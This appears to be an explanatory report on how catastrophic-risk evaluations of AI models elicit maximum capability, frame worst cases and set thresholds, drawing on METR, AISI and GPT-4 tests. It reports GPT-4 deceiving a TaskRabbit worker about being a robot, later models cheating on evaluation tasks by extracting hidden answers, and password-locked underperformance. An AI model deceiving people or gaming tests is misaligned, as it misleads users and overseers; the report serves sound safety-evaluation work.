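# What Makes an AI Assessment a Catastrophic-Risk Test: Elicitation, Worst-Case Framing and Decision Thresholds

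## What separates risk testing from capability benchmarking?

Risk testing assesses whether an AI model could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon, a large cyberattack or the loss of human control over AI systems. Capability benchmarking, which is more common, gives many models the same fixed set of tasks and scores every answer in the same way, to compare the models or follow progress over time. Testers can use the same tasks for either purpose, and the same companies, government institutes and independent groups often do both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, says that companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and model evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

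### Models, agents and leaderboards

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual way of building one. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of internet text, then trains it on additional data to bring its answers closer to what human raters prefer. This second stage is called post-training. Developers now use it to make a model follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests, such as a request for help attacking a hospital's computers.

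A tester learns little about a model's ability from a refusal, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. Testers therefore sometimes use a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data or tasks, can make misuse harder or easier. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to refuse requests for illicit advice, but a criminal with the right access could fine-tune a model to be better at a particular illicit task.

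On its own, a language model only produces text. To do anything else it needs a scaffold, the program around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act in many steps. The model and scaffold together make an agent. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents get ten hours on one powerful chip to improve a smaller model, describes the model as taking in the context, forming plans and picking tools, while the scaffold gives it access to those tools and keeps the loop running. Two teams can therefore get different scores from the same model if they use different scaffolds.

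A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recounts that researchers kept reusing the same test sets so that results stayed comparable, and that leaderboards let them recognise technical achievement and encourage competition. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) is the clearest example of this aim for comparability. It reviewed the datasets that developers had used to test more than 40 language models, found that the testing conditions varied greatly, and then ran 30 prominent models under the same conditions on many kinds of task.

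*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) credits HELM for its standardisation but concludes that it still falls short of a robust evaluation of the models' capabilities, limitations or risks. HELM has a single dataset for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. A reader can use a score on it to compare a model with others on those particular items, but can learn little beyond that.

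### Equal conditions against maximum performance

Capability benchmarks compare models under equal conditions, so the people who run them give every model the same prompt, tools and number of tries. A catastrophic-risk test assesses whether any plausible user could get a particular model past a dangerous threshold. Such users will rewrite the prompt, add tools, try again after a failure and perhaps retrain the model, so testers have to vary these conditions too and look for the highest performance they can get.

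*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical account on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A system can therefore fail a test and still have the underlying capability. This need not matter much for a ranking, since a clumsy prompt that lowers every model's score by ten points leaves the order unchanged. In a risk test, it is a serious problem, because anyone who writes a better prompt can draw out the capability that the test missed.

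Poorly written prompts hurt some models' results more than others', and here the aims of benchmarking and risk testing begin to conflict. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders in every case. How strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the evaluators are trying to learn, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a good one.

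Tailoring the set-up to each model can make scores harder to compare. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies how much tailoring to do for each model as a key question, because the answer affects both comparisons between systems and confidence about the limits of any one of them. If one model gets three weeks of careful work and another gets three days, the gap between their scores may reflect the difference in effort.

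In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) distinguish ranking models, which requires a reliable average over many runs, from finding the frontier, which may take only a few expensive runs. The frontier is best-case performance, meaning what an agent can do with enough resources to get round incidental failures such as a CAPTCHA. They had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which cost about $1,000, too much to repeat hundreds of times. With so few runs, chance variation can exceed the difference between two agents, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that tests like theirs cannot cleanly rank models. They also warn that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence about what an agent will do on a typical day. They suggest publishing the best result alongside a measure that accounts for effort,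 such as the success rate per dollar or pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts.

### One set of exercises, two tests

In an invented example, two groups run the same 100 "capture the flag" hacking exercises on a model called Alder. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes this format, in which the player solves a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, and submits it for points, so a computer can do the marking. One group keeps a public leaderboard. The other works for Alder's developer, which has to decide whether to release the model.

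| | Leaderboard run | Release run |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Alder | The one meant for customers, refusals included | Helpful-only |
| Prompt and scaffold | One simple set-up for all models | Built for Alder and tuned on other exercises |
| Attempts | One per exercise | Ten per exercise |
| Rule agreed beforehand | None | If Alder solves three or more of the ten hardest exercises, no release without extra safeguards |
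| What the group reports | Score and rank | Exercises solved at least once, hardest exercises solved, methods tried |

Alder solves 34 exercises on the leaderboard and ranks below a rival, Birch, which solves 41. Twelve of Alder's failures are refusals, and counting them as failures is reasonable here because a customer would run into them too.

In the release run, Alder solves 71 exercises at least once. Some of the rise comes from the absence of refusals, some from better tools and some from repeated attempts. If Alder has a one-in-ten chance of solving a given exercise, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. An attacker who loses nothing by failing benefits from all ten attempts.

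Alder's 71 would not be a fair leaderboard score, because Birch had one attempt and a plain set-up and might have reached 80 with the same care. Birch's score has no bearing on the developer's decision. The developer adds safeguards before release because Alder solved four of the ten hardest exercises. Alder solved none of those ten in the leaderboard run, and a developer who had looked only at that run would have released the model without the safeguards. The 37 points between the runs are an elicitation gap, the difference between the score a tester obtains and the score reachable with more effort. The full gap may be larger, since the team stopped at ten attempts.

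The exercises themselves never changed. A test about hacking, or chemistry, or biology does not become a risk test through its subject matter.

### The three marks

Elicitation effort is the work testers do after training to bring out what a model can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolding, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. Benchmarkers do some of this too, and a company that wants to top a leaderboard may do a great deal of it without considering risk. The AI Security Institute describes a pilot scheme with tiers of effort: automated tests that take a few days and give low confidence that the result is the model's best; one to two weeks of work that includes elicitation by hand; and, if the findings are worrying enough, several weeks with expert attackers and possibly studies of human users. Even so, its staff wrote that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to elicit as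 much as a well-motivated actor could. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers as requiring signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the capabilities of potential misusers.

Worst-case framing means that testers choose their tasks, imagined user and statistics with the worst plausible outcome in mind. They start from a threat model, which states who could cause harm, with what resources, by what steps, and where the AI would help. Testers often can't safely test the harm itself, so they use a proxy task, a safer or simpler task whose result stands in for the dangerous ability, and must then show that the proxy is a good one. For statistics, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests mean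 accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. A tester who imagines a lone amateur has framed a milder worst case than one who imagines a government laboratory, and people can disagree about which is plausible enough to prepare for.

A decision threshold sets out what action a test result will lead to before anyone has seen the result. It is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that further safeguards or limits will apply. Gekker and colleagues argue that test designers should start with the decision, then write the threat model, then identify the ability that would make the critical difference to an attacker, and only then set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. In their worked example, the decision is whether to allow deployment, and the attacker is a software developer who works at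 a power plant or similar site and has no security training. Because this person already knows how to program and knows the site, the critical ability is moving between machines inside the network while running malicious code. One possible threshold is doing this with a high probability of evading standard security software.

Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle their disagreements about the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute over what counts as dangerous does far more damage after the model has been scored. They warn that a test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a reckless release, while one that is too strict can hold back a useful model and have less credibility when a real danger appears. Some thresholds are firmer than others. A developer may promise to look at the results, name an ability in general terms, or fix a score together with a safety margin,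 which is a gap between the measured score and the threshold that allows for error and later improvement. The AI Security Institute called a full set of clearly defined thresholds a "gold standard" and described its own work on them as a beginning.

### The GPT-4 tests and the 2023 blueprint

An early test of this kind took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, whose staff wanted to know whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, they built a simple scaffold, a loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could make more money,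 set up copies of itself and become more robust.

The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. In one episode, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

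ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. The strength of that finding depends on the elicitation, which was modest. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI itself wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. The exercise did use worst-case framing, since it tested for secret self-copying rather than everyday usefulness. But the testers had no settled threshold. When the interviewer in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4* asked one of the evaluators how they would decide that a model was too dangerous to release, the evaluator said they were "still thinking about how exactly this will work".

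ARC's testing team later became a separate organisation, METR. In December 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability that ARC had tested. An agent with this ability can acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new challenges in the wild. They hoped that measuring it would inform decisions on security, monitoring and alignment.

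*Model evaluation for extreme risks* set out the general plan in May 2023. Shevlane, Farquhar and 19 colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, observed that very few existing evaluations deliberately targeted extreme risks, and they divided the new work in two. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm. The paper lists nine abilities to look for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. Alignment evaluations test whether the model has a propensity to cause such harm, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

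Shevlane and colleagues expected testers to need better prompts or further training to draw out abilities that a model does not show by default. Their example was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. They also wanted models tested with and without external tools, and throughout development, because a model that has been through safety training may be a poor guide to the version before that training. They offered no way to judge when a tester has tried hard enough. They warned that a good elicitation technique is also useful to a bad actor with a similar model, so testers should be cautious about sharing it. Test data pose a similar problem, since someone could fine-tune a model on them. A risk tester may therefore have good reason to keep part of the method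 private, whereas the makers of a leaderboard want everyone to have it.

"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" defines extreme risks by the scale of harm, for example tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. It proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Because of this assumption, evaluators don't have to estimate the hardest quantity, which is how likely it is that someone such as a terrorist will misuse the model. A model can therefore be labelled highly dangerous even when the chance of misuse is remote. The label doesn't forbid release, but it does require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about the model's behaviour.

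In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues tied test results to decisions about training, deployment and security, and to what a developer tells outsiders. A worrying result could lead a developer to delay or pause a training run, train a smaller model, cancel or restrict a release, or isolate the model behind stronger security. The scheme also covers use inside the company, such as a coding assistant for the developer's own engineers. The paper discusses capability thresholds mainly as something developers might report to one another, set high enough to avoid giving away commercial detail. The trigger for a delay or pause is a "sufficiently concerning" result, but the paper does not define that phrase or specify the score at which a decision would change. Companies' own safety frameworks later set out to fill that gap.

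## How do evaluators draw out the most a model can do?

Shevlane and colleagues expected testers to bring out abilities that a model does not show by default, but gave them no way to tell when they had tried hard enough. In March 2024, METR published guidelines that give testers a way to judge this. The guidelines are meant to produce a score for what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without evaluators having to do all of that work. Evaluators make basic improvements, study how the model still fails, and judge which of those failures someone else could easily fix.

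METR gave several reasons for not testing a model exactly as it comes. Users may have better prompts and tools, and someone may fine-tune the model after stealing it or after the developer releases it openly. Outside evaluators may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder to do.

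### A competent agent first

Evaluators first fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools, and pursue a goal over many steps. They then give it the best scaffold available, which must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands on a computer and see the results, and manage tasks too long for its context window. METR supplied some simple agents but expected the large companies to have much better ones. Evaluators who have several versions of the model or the scaffold should use whichever scores highest.

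As a sanity check, evaluators can compare a new model with its predecessors on basic skills, such as using the right format for a tool. If the new model is noticeably worse, they have probably set it up badly.

They then need two sets of tasks, a development set for practice and a test set for the final score. They run the agent on the development set, read the records of its failures, fix what they can and run it again. They may stop once they have dealt with every trivial failure and have either addressed all the major types of failure or fixed the five most important and found that new types keep appearing. This rule is the closest the guidelines come to defining "hard enough", and it depends on how many problems have been fixed, whatever the score.

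### Spurious, real and trade-off failures

METR sorts failures by how easily someone could remove them. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a fix that works on one kind of task will work on nearly all the others. For example, the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. The failure should also recur in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates the difficulty of its tasks rather than sometimes overestimating it.

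A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or cannot use something it read much earlier. METR puts "real" in quotation marks, which is reasonable because the cause may be a limit of the model or the lack of a sophisticated tool that nobody has built yet.

Trade-off failures fall between these. They are easy to correct on any one task, but the correction may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step for mistakes may run out of budget. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt on tasks that need care.

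| Failure | On the development tasks | On the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix every one | Fix and run again, repair by hand and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Trade-off | Find a reasonable general fix, or decide to patch each case | Patch if that was the decision; otherwise leave as a failure |
| Real | Make an honest effort to remove it | Leave as a failure |

METR allows evaluators to correct test tasks after scoring has begun, although people who build benchmarks normally leave them alone at that stage. Someone who stole the model, or a determined user, would repair a truncated prompt in minutes, so a score that includes the truncation understates the danger. However, allowing corrections means evaluators have to use judgement on the same tasks that produce the result. METR therefore suggests that a third party read the records of the test runs and confirm that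 every counted failure has an explanation and belongs to a permitted category.

### Forty, sixty-five or eighty

Suppose evaluators run an agent once on each of 100 test tasks, and it succeeds on 40. They read the other 60 records and find 25 spurious failures, 15 trade-offs and 20 real failures.

The model's leaderboard score would be 40 per cent. Evaluators who follow METR and count each spurious failure as a success would report 65. If they also decided during development to patch over trade-offs, they would report 80, leaving only the 20 real failures. If they instead tried to fix the trade-offs on the development tasks, and the fixes did not carry over to the 15 trade-off failures here, the figure would stay at 65. A developer that had promised extra safeguards at 60 would have to provide them at 65 or 80, but not at 40.

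The result also depends on how evaluators correct a spurious failure. Counting the run as a success assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. Among the 75 runs without a spurious failure, the agent succeeded on 40, or 53 per cent. If the 25 spoiled runs succeed at the same rate when repeated, they add about 13 successes, for a total of 53. Counting all 25 as successes gives 65. METR permits either method, so two careful teams could report either total from the same records.

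Spurious failures and trade-offs can be hard to tell apart. METR lists giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure and giving up on a particular approach too easily as a trade-off, but both often occur in the same run.

### Checks, declarations and an admission

METR asks evaluators to check for signs of problems before reporting a score. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same ten-point task may be crashing, getting lucky, or reading vague instructions in two different ways. Success should fall steadily as tasks get harder. Poor results on easy tasks point to poor elicitation, and a few successes on very hard ones suggest that a lucky guess can earn marks. If the agent does far better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluators have probably overfitted by tuning it to quirks of the development tasks.

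Evaluators have some freedom to exclude or repeat runs, and METR treats a significantly lower score after they have done so as evidence of gaming. The check is deliberately one-sided because a company trying to stay under a threshold, unlike one trying to top a leaderboard, gains from a low score and might be tempted to write off awkward successes as flukes. METR therefore sets a higher bar for discarding a success than for excusing a failure. Evaluators who think a model has memorised a solution need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotation, and a surprisingly good result is not enough by itself.

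METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is as expected. A harder, optional check uses a model trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password.

At the end, the evaluators write a report and sign declarations that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin covers what further elicitation, scale or time would add. METR asks only that no known approach would predictably bring a large gain. The evaluators need not rule out every surprise, since another team trying a hundred strategies might well find one that works within a week. METR hoped to check such declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the forecast with what agents later achieved.

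METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three types of failure are natural groups that behave as described. According to METR's *Resources* (version 0.1), the collection that includes the guidelines, a small, experienced team could hopefully do the work within a month, but reading and correcting failures by hand takes a lot of labour. The result may be too low if evaluators miss or misclassify an easily fixable failure, and too high if they excuse a real one.

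### What METR does now

METR's later reports still review failures and recalculate results, but in a different unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50 per cent time horizon, the time that humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

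METR applied this measure to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and got 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. It then checked whether that figure might be much too low. Its staff read failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. The staff warned that this exercise was heavily biased because they had looked for faults only in failed runs. Removing the tasks also raised the estimate for the older GPT-5 by about 28 per cent, the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models did not change.

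A second correction lowered the estimate instead. The model sometimes cheated, passing a task without doing what was required. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, human reviewers confirmed 14, and METR scored those 14 as failures. If METR had counted them as successes and also dropped the seven faulty tasks, the estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR judged that even this would be well below a dangerous level, so these choices mattered little.

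The 2024 guidelines treated suspect successes as a side issue, but by June 2026 they mattered a great deal. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run on its simplest scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how the cheating runs are counted. It is about 11 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if they are thrown out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, which is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. The highest figure is over twenty times the lowest, while the invented example ranged only from 40 to 80. METR did not regard any of the three as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term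 trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

METR also leans more on the developer than it planned to in 2024. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR introduced a list of assurances for OpenAI to answer when it tested GPT-5 that summer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. Evaluators were meant to sign a similar declaration, but this one comes from the company, which knows its model best and has an interest in the result. METR did not verify the statements independently and wrote that its assessment assumed they were true. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for Codex, its coding scaffold, and a version of the model called "railfree", which suggests that it lacked the usual guardrails.

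Most recently, METR has changed what it assesses, and its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered both the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and how those companies were using them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence on capabilities: six benchmarks, four of them its own; eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems; and information from the companies about their internal use of agents. The judgement therefore doesn't depend on a single score. For risks from misaligned AI, METR considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising than testing each model on its release.

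### The UK protocol

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods so inconsistent that teams could rarely build on each other's findings. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for running each attempt to improve a model's score as a proper experiment.

Researchers first choose a baseline, a plain set-up to compare against. Without one, they can't tell whether an elaborate scaffold that scores 60 helped. They also decide what type of analysis to do, run a small pilot, and keep the data they tune on separate from the data they test on. On technique, the checklist covers prompt design, tool use and fixing glaring failures, and AISI treats parts of it as norms that will change with experience.

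At AISI, researchers report negative as well as positive results to their colleagues to avoid duplicated effort. A record of negative results is also needed to support a claim that evaluators have reached a model's limit, because that claim is only as strong as the list of methods that failed to raise the score.

AISI also asks which attacker's best effort the tester is trying to match. Malicious actors differ in their skill with these techniques, in the knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in the computing power they can afford. A lone amateur might manage careful prompting and a few retries, while a well-funded group could run many copies of the model that criticise one another's work, and might also retrain it. On this view, a model has a different maximum score for each kind of attacker, and a tester who reports a single figure should state which attacker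 it represents. AISI also suggests using the highest score as an easy way to forecast what later models may do without an elaborate set-up.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended a three-way split of the tasks, which it took from AISI. Evaluators inspect a handful of tasks by hand, perhaps two to five, and tune on about 70 to 80 per cent. They keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score and do not look at them while tuning. The Network calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also recommends logging every change, with its reason and effect, and checking for cheating, with measures such as cutting off internet access where a task does not need it.

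Using most of the tasks for tuning makes the final score less precise. If a test has 100 tasks and the evaluators keep 22 for the final score, each task is worth four and a half points, and a model that succeeds half the time will commonly score ten points above or below its true rate by chance. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and with a very large set of tasks there is no need to use three-quarters of them for tuning. The Network's rule is stricter than METR's, which lets evaluators return to the test tasks to repair spurious failures. METR's approach is therefore less likely to underrate the model, but it leaves more risk that evaluators will convince themselves a higher score is justified.

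### What METR's effort added to GPT-4

Elicitation is worthwhile only if it raises scores enough to matter. Alongside its 2024 guidelines, METR tried to measure the increase so that evaluators could judge how much more ability a developer, or someone who stole the model, might later bring out. The experiment dates from the GPT-4 era, but few others have separated the effect of the developer's own post-training from that of the testers' work.

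METR assembled what it called a grab bag of 195 tasks in 12 families. About 40 per cent of the weight was on coding and other computer work, such as repairing a faulty server or building a simple web service, and on a few security and machine-learning exercises. The rest was on question answering, estimation and puzzles, a share that METR considered too large. None of the tasks were used to build the agents. On each task, an agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and by that point performance had levelled off.

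The team built four scaffolds of increasing complexity, roughly retracing its own progress over the previous year:

- The basic one let the model run commands and Python code through a plain text format.
- The "chat" version used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- The "all tools" version added web browsing, file editing, vision and aids to structured reasoning.
- The most elaborate version generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a second model rated highest. The team had trained that second model on 8,947 human ratings.

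To measure OpenAI's contribution, METR kept the basic scaffold and changed the model. The raw GPT-4, trained only to predict text, succeeded on 5 per cent of the tasks, give or take 2 points. The June 2023 release, after OpenAI's post-training, succeeded on 30 per cent, give or take 6. METR then measured its own contribution by keeping the June release and changing the scaffold. With the best scaffold, the model succeeded on 38 per cent, give or take 6.

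The first gain is about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 inside METR's best scaffold. The second, of 8 points, was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance in which tasks were in the set. METR tentatively concluded that evaluators must not test a raw model, but that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, improving its performance dramatically is not easy.

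Careless scaffolding could also lower the score. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a ReAct loop built with the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold when running the same model.

METR listed reasons why the gains it measured could be too large or too small. It chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult, and for some families kept only those on which an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had some success, which would exaggerate the differences between agents of about that level. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5 per cent is probably too low and the gain from post-training too large. The gains could be too small because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, without access to the model's internals, and left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Its tasks also did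 not test dangerous abilities, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement in those than in ordinary coding and question answering.

METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain. The 8 points are what one capable team achieved with limited access, so they are too narrow a basis for a general allowance for unexplored ability.

### Counting improvements as training compute

AISI gives a more dramatic figure, reporting research indicating that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build it. The figure appears to come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), although that paper's finding is not quite a range from five to twenty.

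Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test are not the same achievement. To compare improvements across tests, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more compute a developer would need to get the same improvement by training a bigger model. For example, a model trained with compute C might score 40 on a test, and 55 with a calculator. If a model of the same family needs compute C′ to reach 55 without one, the compute-equivalent gain of the calculator is C′ divided by C, so the gain is 5 if C′ is five times C.

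Estimates of how much a technique improves a model were made from other people's published results, without training new models, so they often gave only a lower bound. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the technique was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute on those tests. On a set of question-answering tests, Toolformer's best comparison was with a model that had taken about seven times the compute, so the same technique can be worth quite different amounts on different tests.

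Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute a model would need to match the improvement from each technique they surveyed. Most techniques matched more than a 5-fold increase, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Asking a model to think step by step matched more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks. At the high end, training on carefully cleaned scientific data and then taking the most common of many answers matched more than a 2,000-fold increase on two mathematics benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but they thought the collection was informative about what such techniques typically achieve.

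A technique can raise a model's score on one benchmark as much as five times the training compute would, without making the model as useful overall. A bigger model tends to improve at everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Testers in 2026 also cannot expect to get these gains again, because developers already apply several of the techniques before release, including tool use, step-by-step reasoning and training on examples of people following instructions. This fits METR's result, in which most of the improvement came from the developer's post-training and little from the testers' additions.

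The cost estimates have held up better. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for GPT-4's training at around $50 million, so these shares come to $500,000 and $5,000. Some techniques cost nothing in advance but made each answer up to a hundred times more expensive, which hardly deters someone who needs only one answer. In 2023 very few organisations could train GPT-4, but many could afford to improve it. The paper therefore proposed a safety buffer, with protections that start at a lower level of ability than the one thought dangerous.

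### The gap in newer models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly give the elicitation gap in points on a test, and its size varies between them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports an earlier result by Pimpale and colleagues for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software. The model solved 33 per cent of the tasks with low elicitation effort and 62.2 per cent with high effort.

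Starace's own experiment held more things constant. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model tried each question three times in each of three scaffolds. The first was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, the second wrote a full plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

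The choice of scaffold changed Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points, and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted before the experiment that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results contradicted this. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from the structured scaffolds.

The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. The simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, which an evaluator looking for a maximum would not do. Chance alone will usually produce a small gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, because that gap can never be negative.

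Critics doubted that METR's general-purpose scaffolds could match Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI tune for their own models. METR (2026) compared them on its time-horizon tasks and found almost no gap. Across repeated resamples of the data, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop with Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7 per cent of samples. Codex beat METR's scaffold with GPT-5 in only 14.5 per cent, so if anything it was worse. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its result.

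This may be because companies built these tools for a person who checks in on the work. According to the run records, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. The researcher conceded that the tools were only roughly connected to METR's system and that better prompts might help moderately. METR's earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a similar result. Codex gave a time horizon of under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes from METR's own scaffold, although the two ran on slightly different sets of tasks.

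Starace compared scaffolds that differed in structure and had received little tuning, while METR compared its own well-developed scaffolds with commercial ones, so the two results are compatible. Neither result provides a figure that evaluators could apply to a new model. According to Starace, METR's time-horizon team spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models, did less for the others, and considered its published numbers reasonable lower bounds.

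A scaffold can also do so much that the model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared seven models on one type of task, first inside a scaffold that automated nearly everything. All seven submitted identical answers on every run, so the score reflected the scaffold, not the models. With most of the automation removed, their results ranged from complete success to complete failure. The first result is still useful to a risk tester, since an attacker could use the same scaffold. But it shows that the danger comes from the scaffold, which a weaker model could use just as well, so withholding the stronger model would do little to reduce it.

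Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, predictions of a model's absolute score got worse, but the ranking of models stayed stable. This matters for capability thresholds because they depend on absolute scores.

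## What does it mean to test for the worst case?

Testing for catastrophic risk requires deciding what the worst case is, as well as raising the model's score. Testers use "worst case" in three senses. Some mean the most capable plausible attacker, such as a well-funded group that retrains the model. Others mean a harmful output so rare that a model might produce it once in a million answers. Others mean the gravest consequence, and give help with causing a pandemic far more weight than help with petty forgery. A test can cover one of these and miss the other two.

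### What an average leaves out

Suppose 1,000 people each send a harmful request to an imaginary model called Cedar, and Cedar refuses 998 of them. Its average score is 99.8 per cent.

Skilled attackers barely change that figure. If ten experts joined the test and all got past the refusals, the score would fall only to 98.8 per cent. The test may also miss rare outputs. If Cedar gives dangerous help once in every 10,000 requests of some kind, a test of 1,000 such requests has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, but ten million requests would produce that help about 1,000 times. The score doesn't reflect how serious a failure is, because each one lowers it by a tenth of a point, whether Cedar helped with a parking permit or with a pathogen.

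Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. Testers of catastrophic risk mostly account for severity when they pick the subject, testing for help with biological weapons rather than shoplifting. Within the subject, they usually count every question equally, although an attacker may need only the one answer that is hard to find elsewhere.

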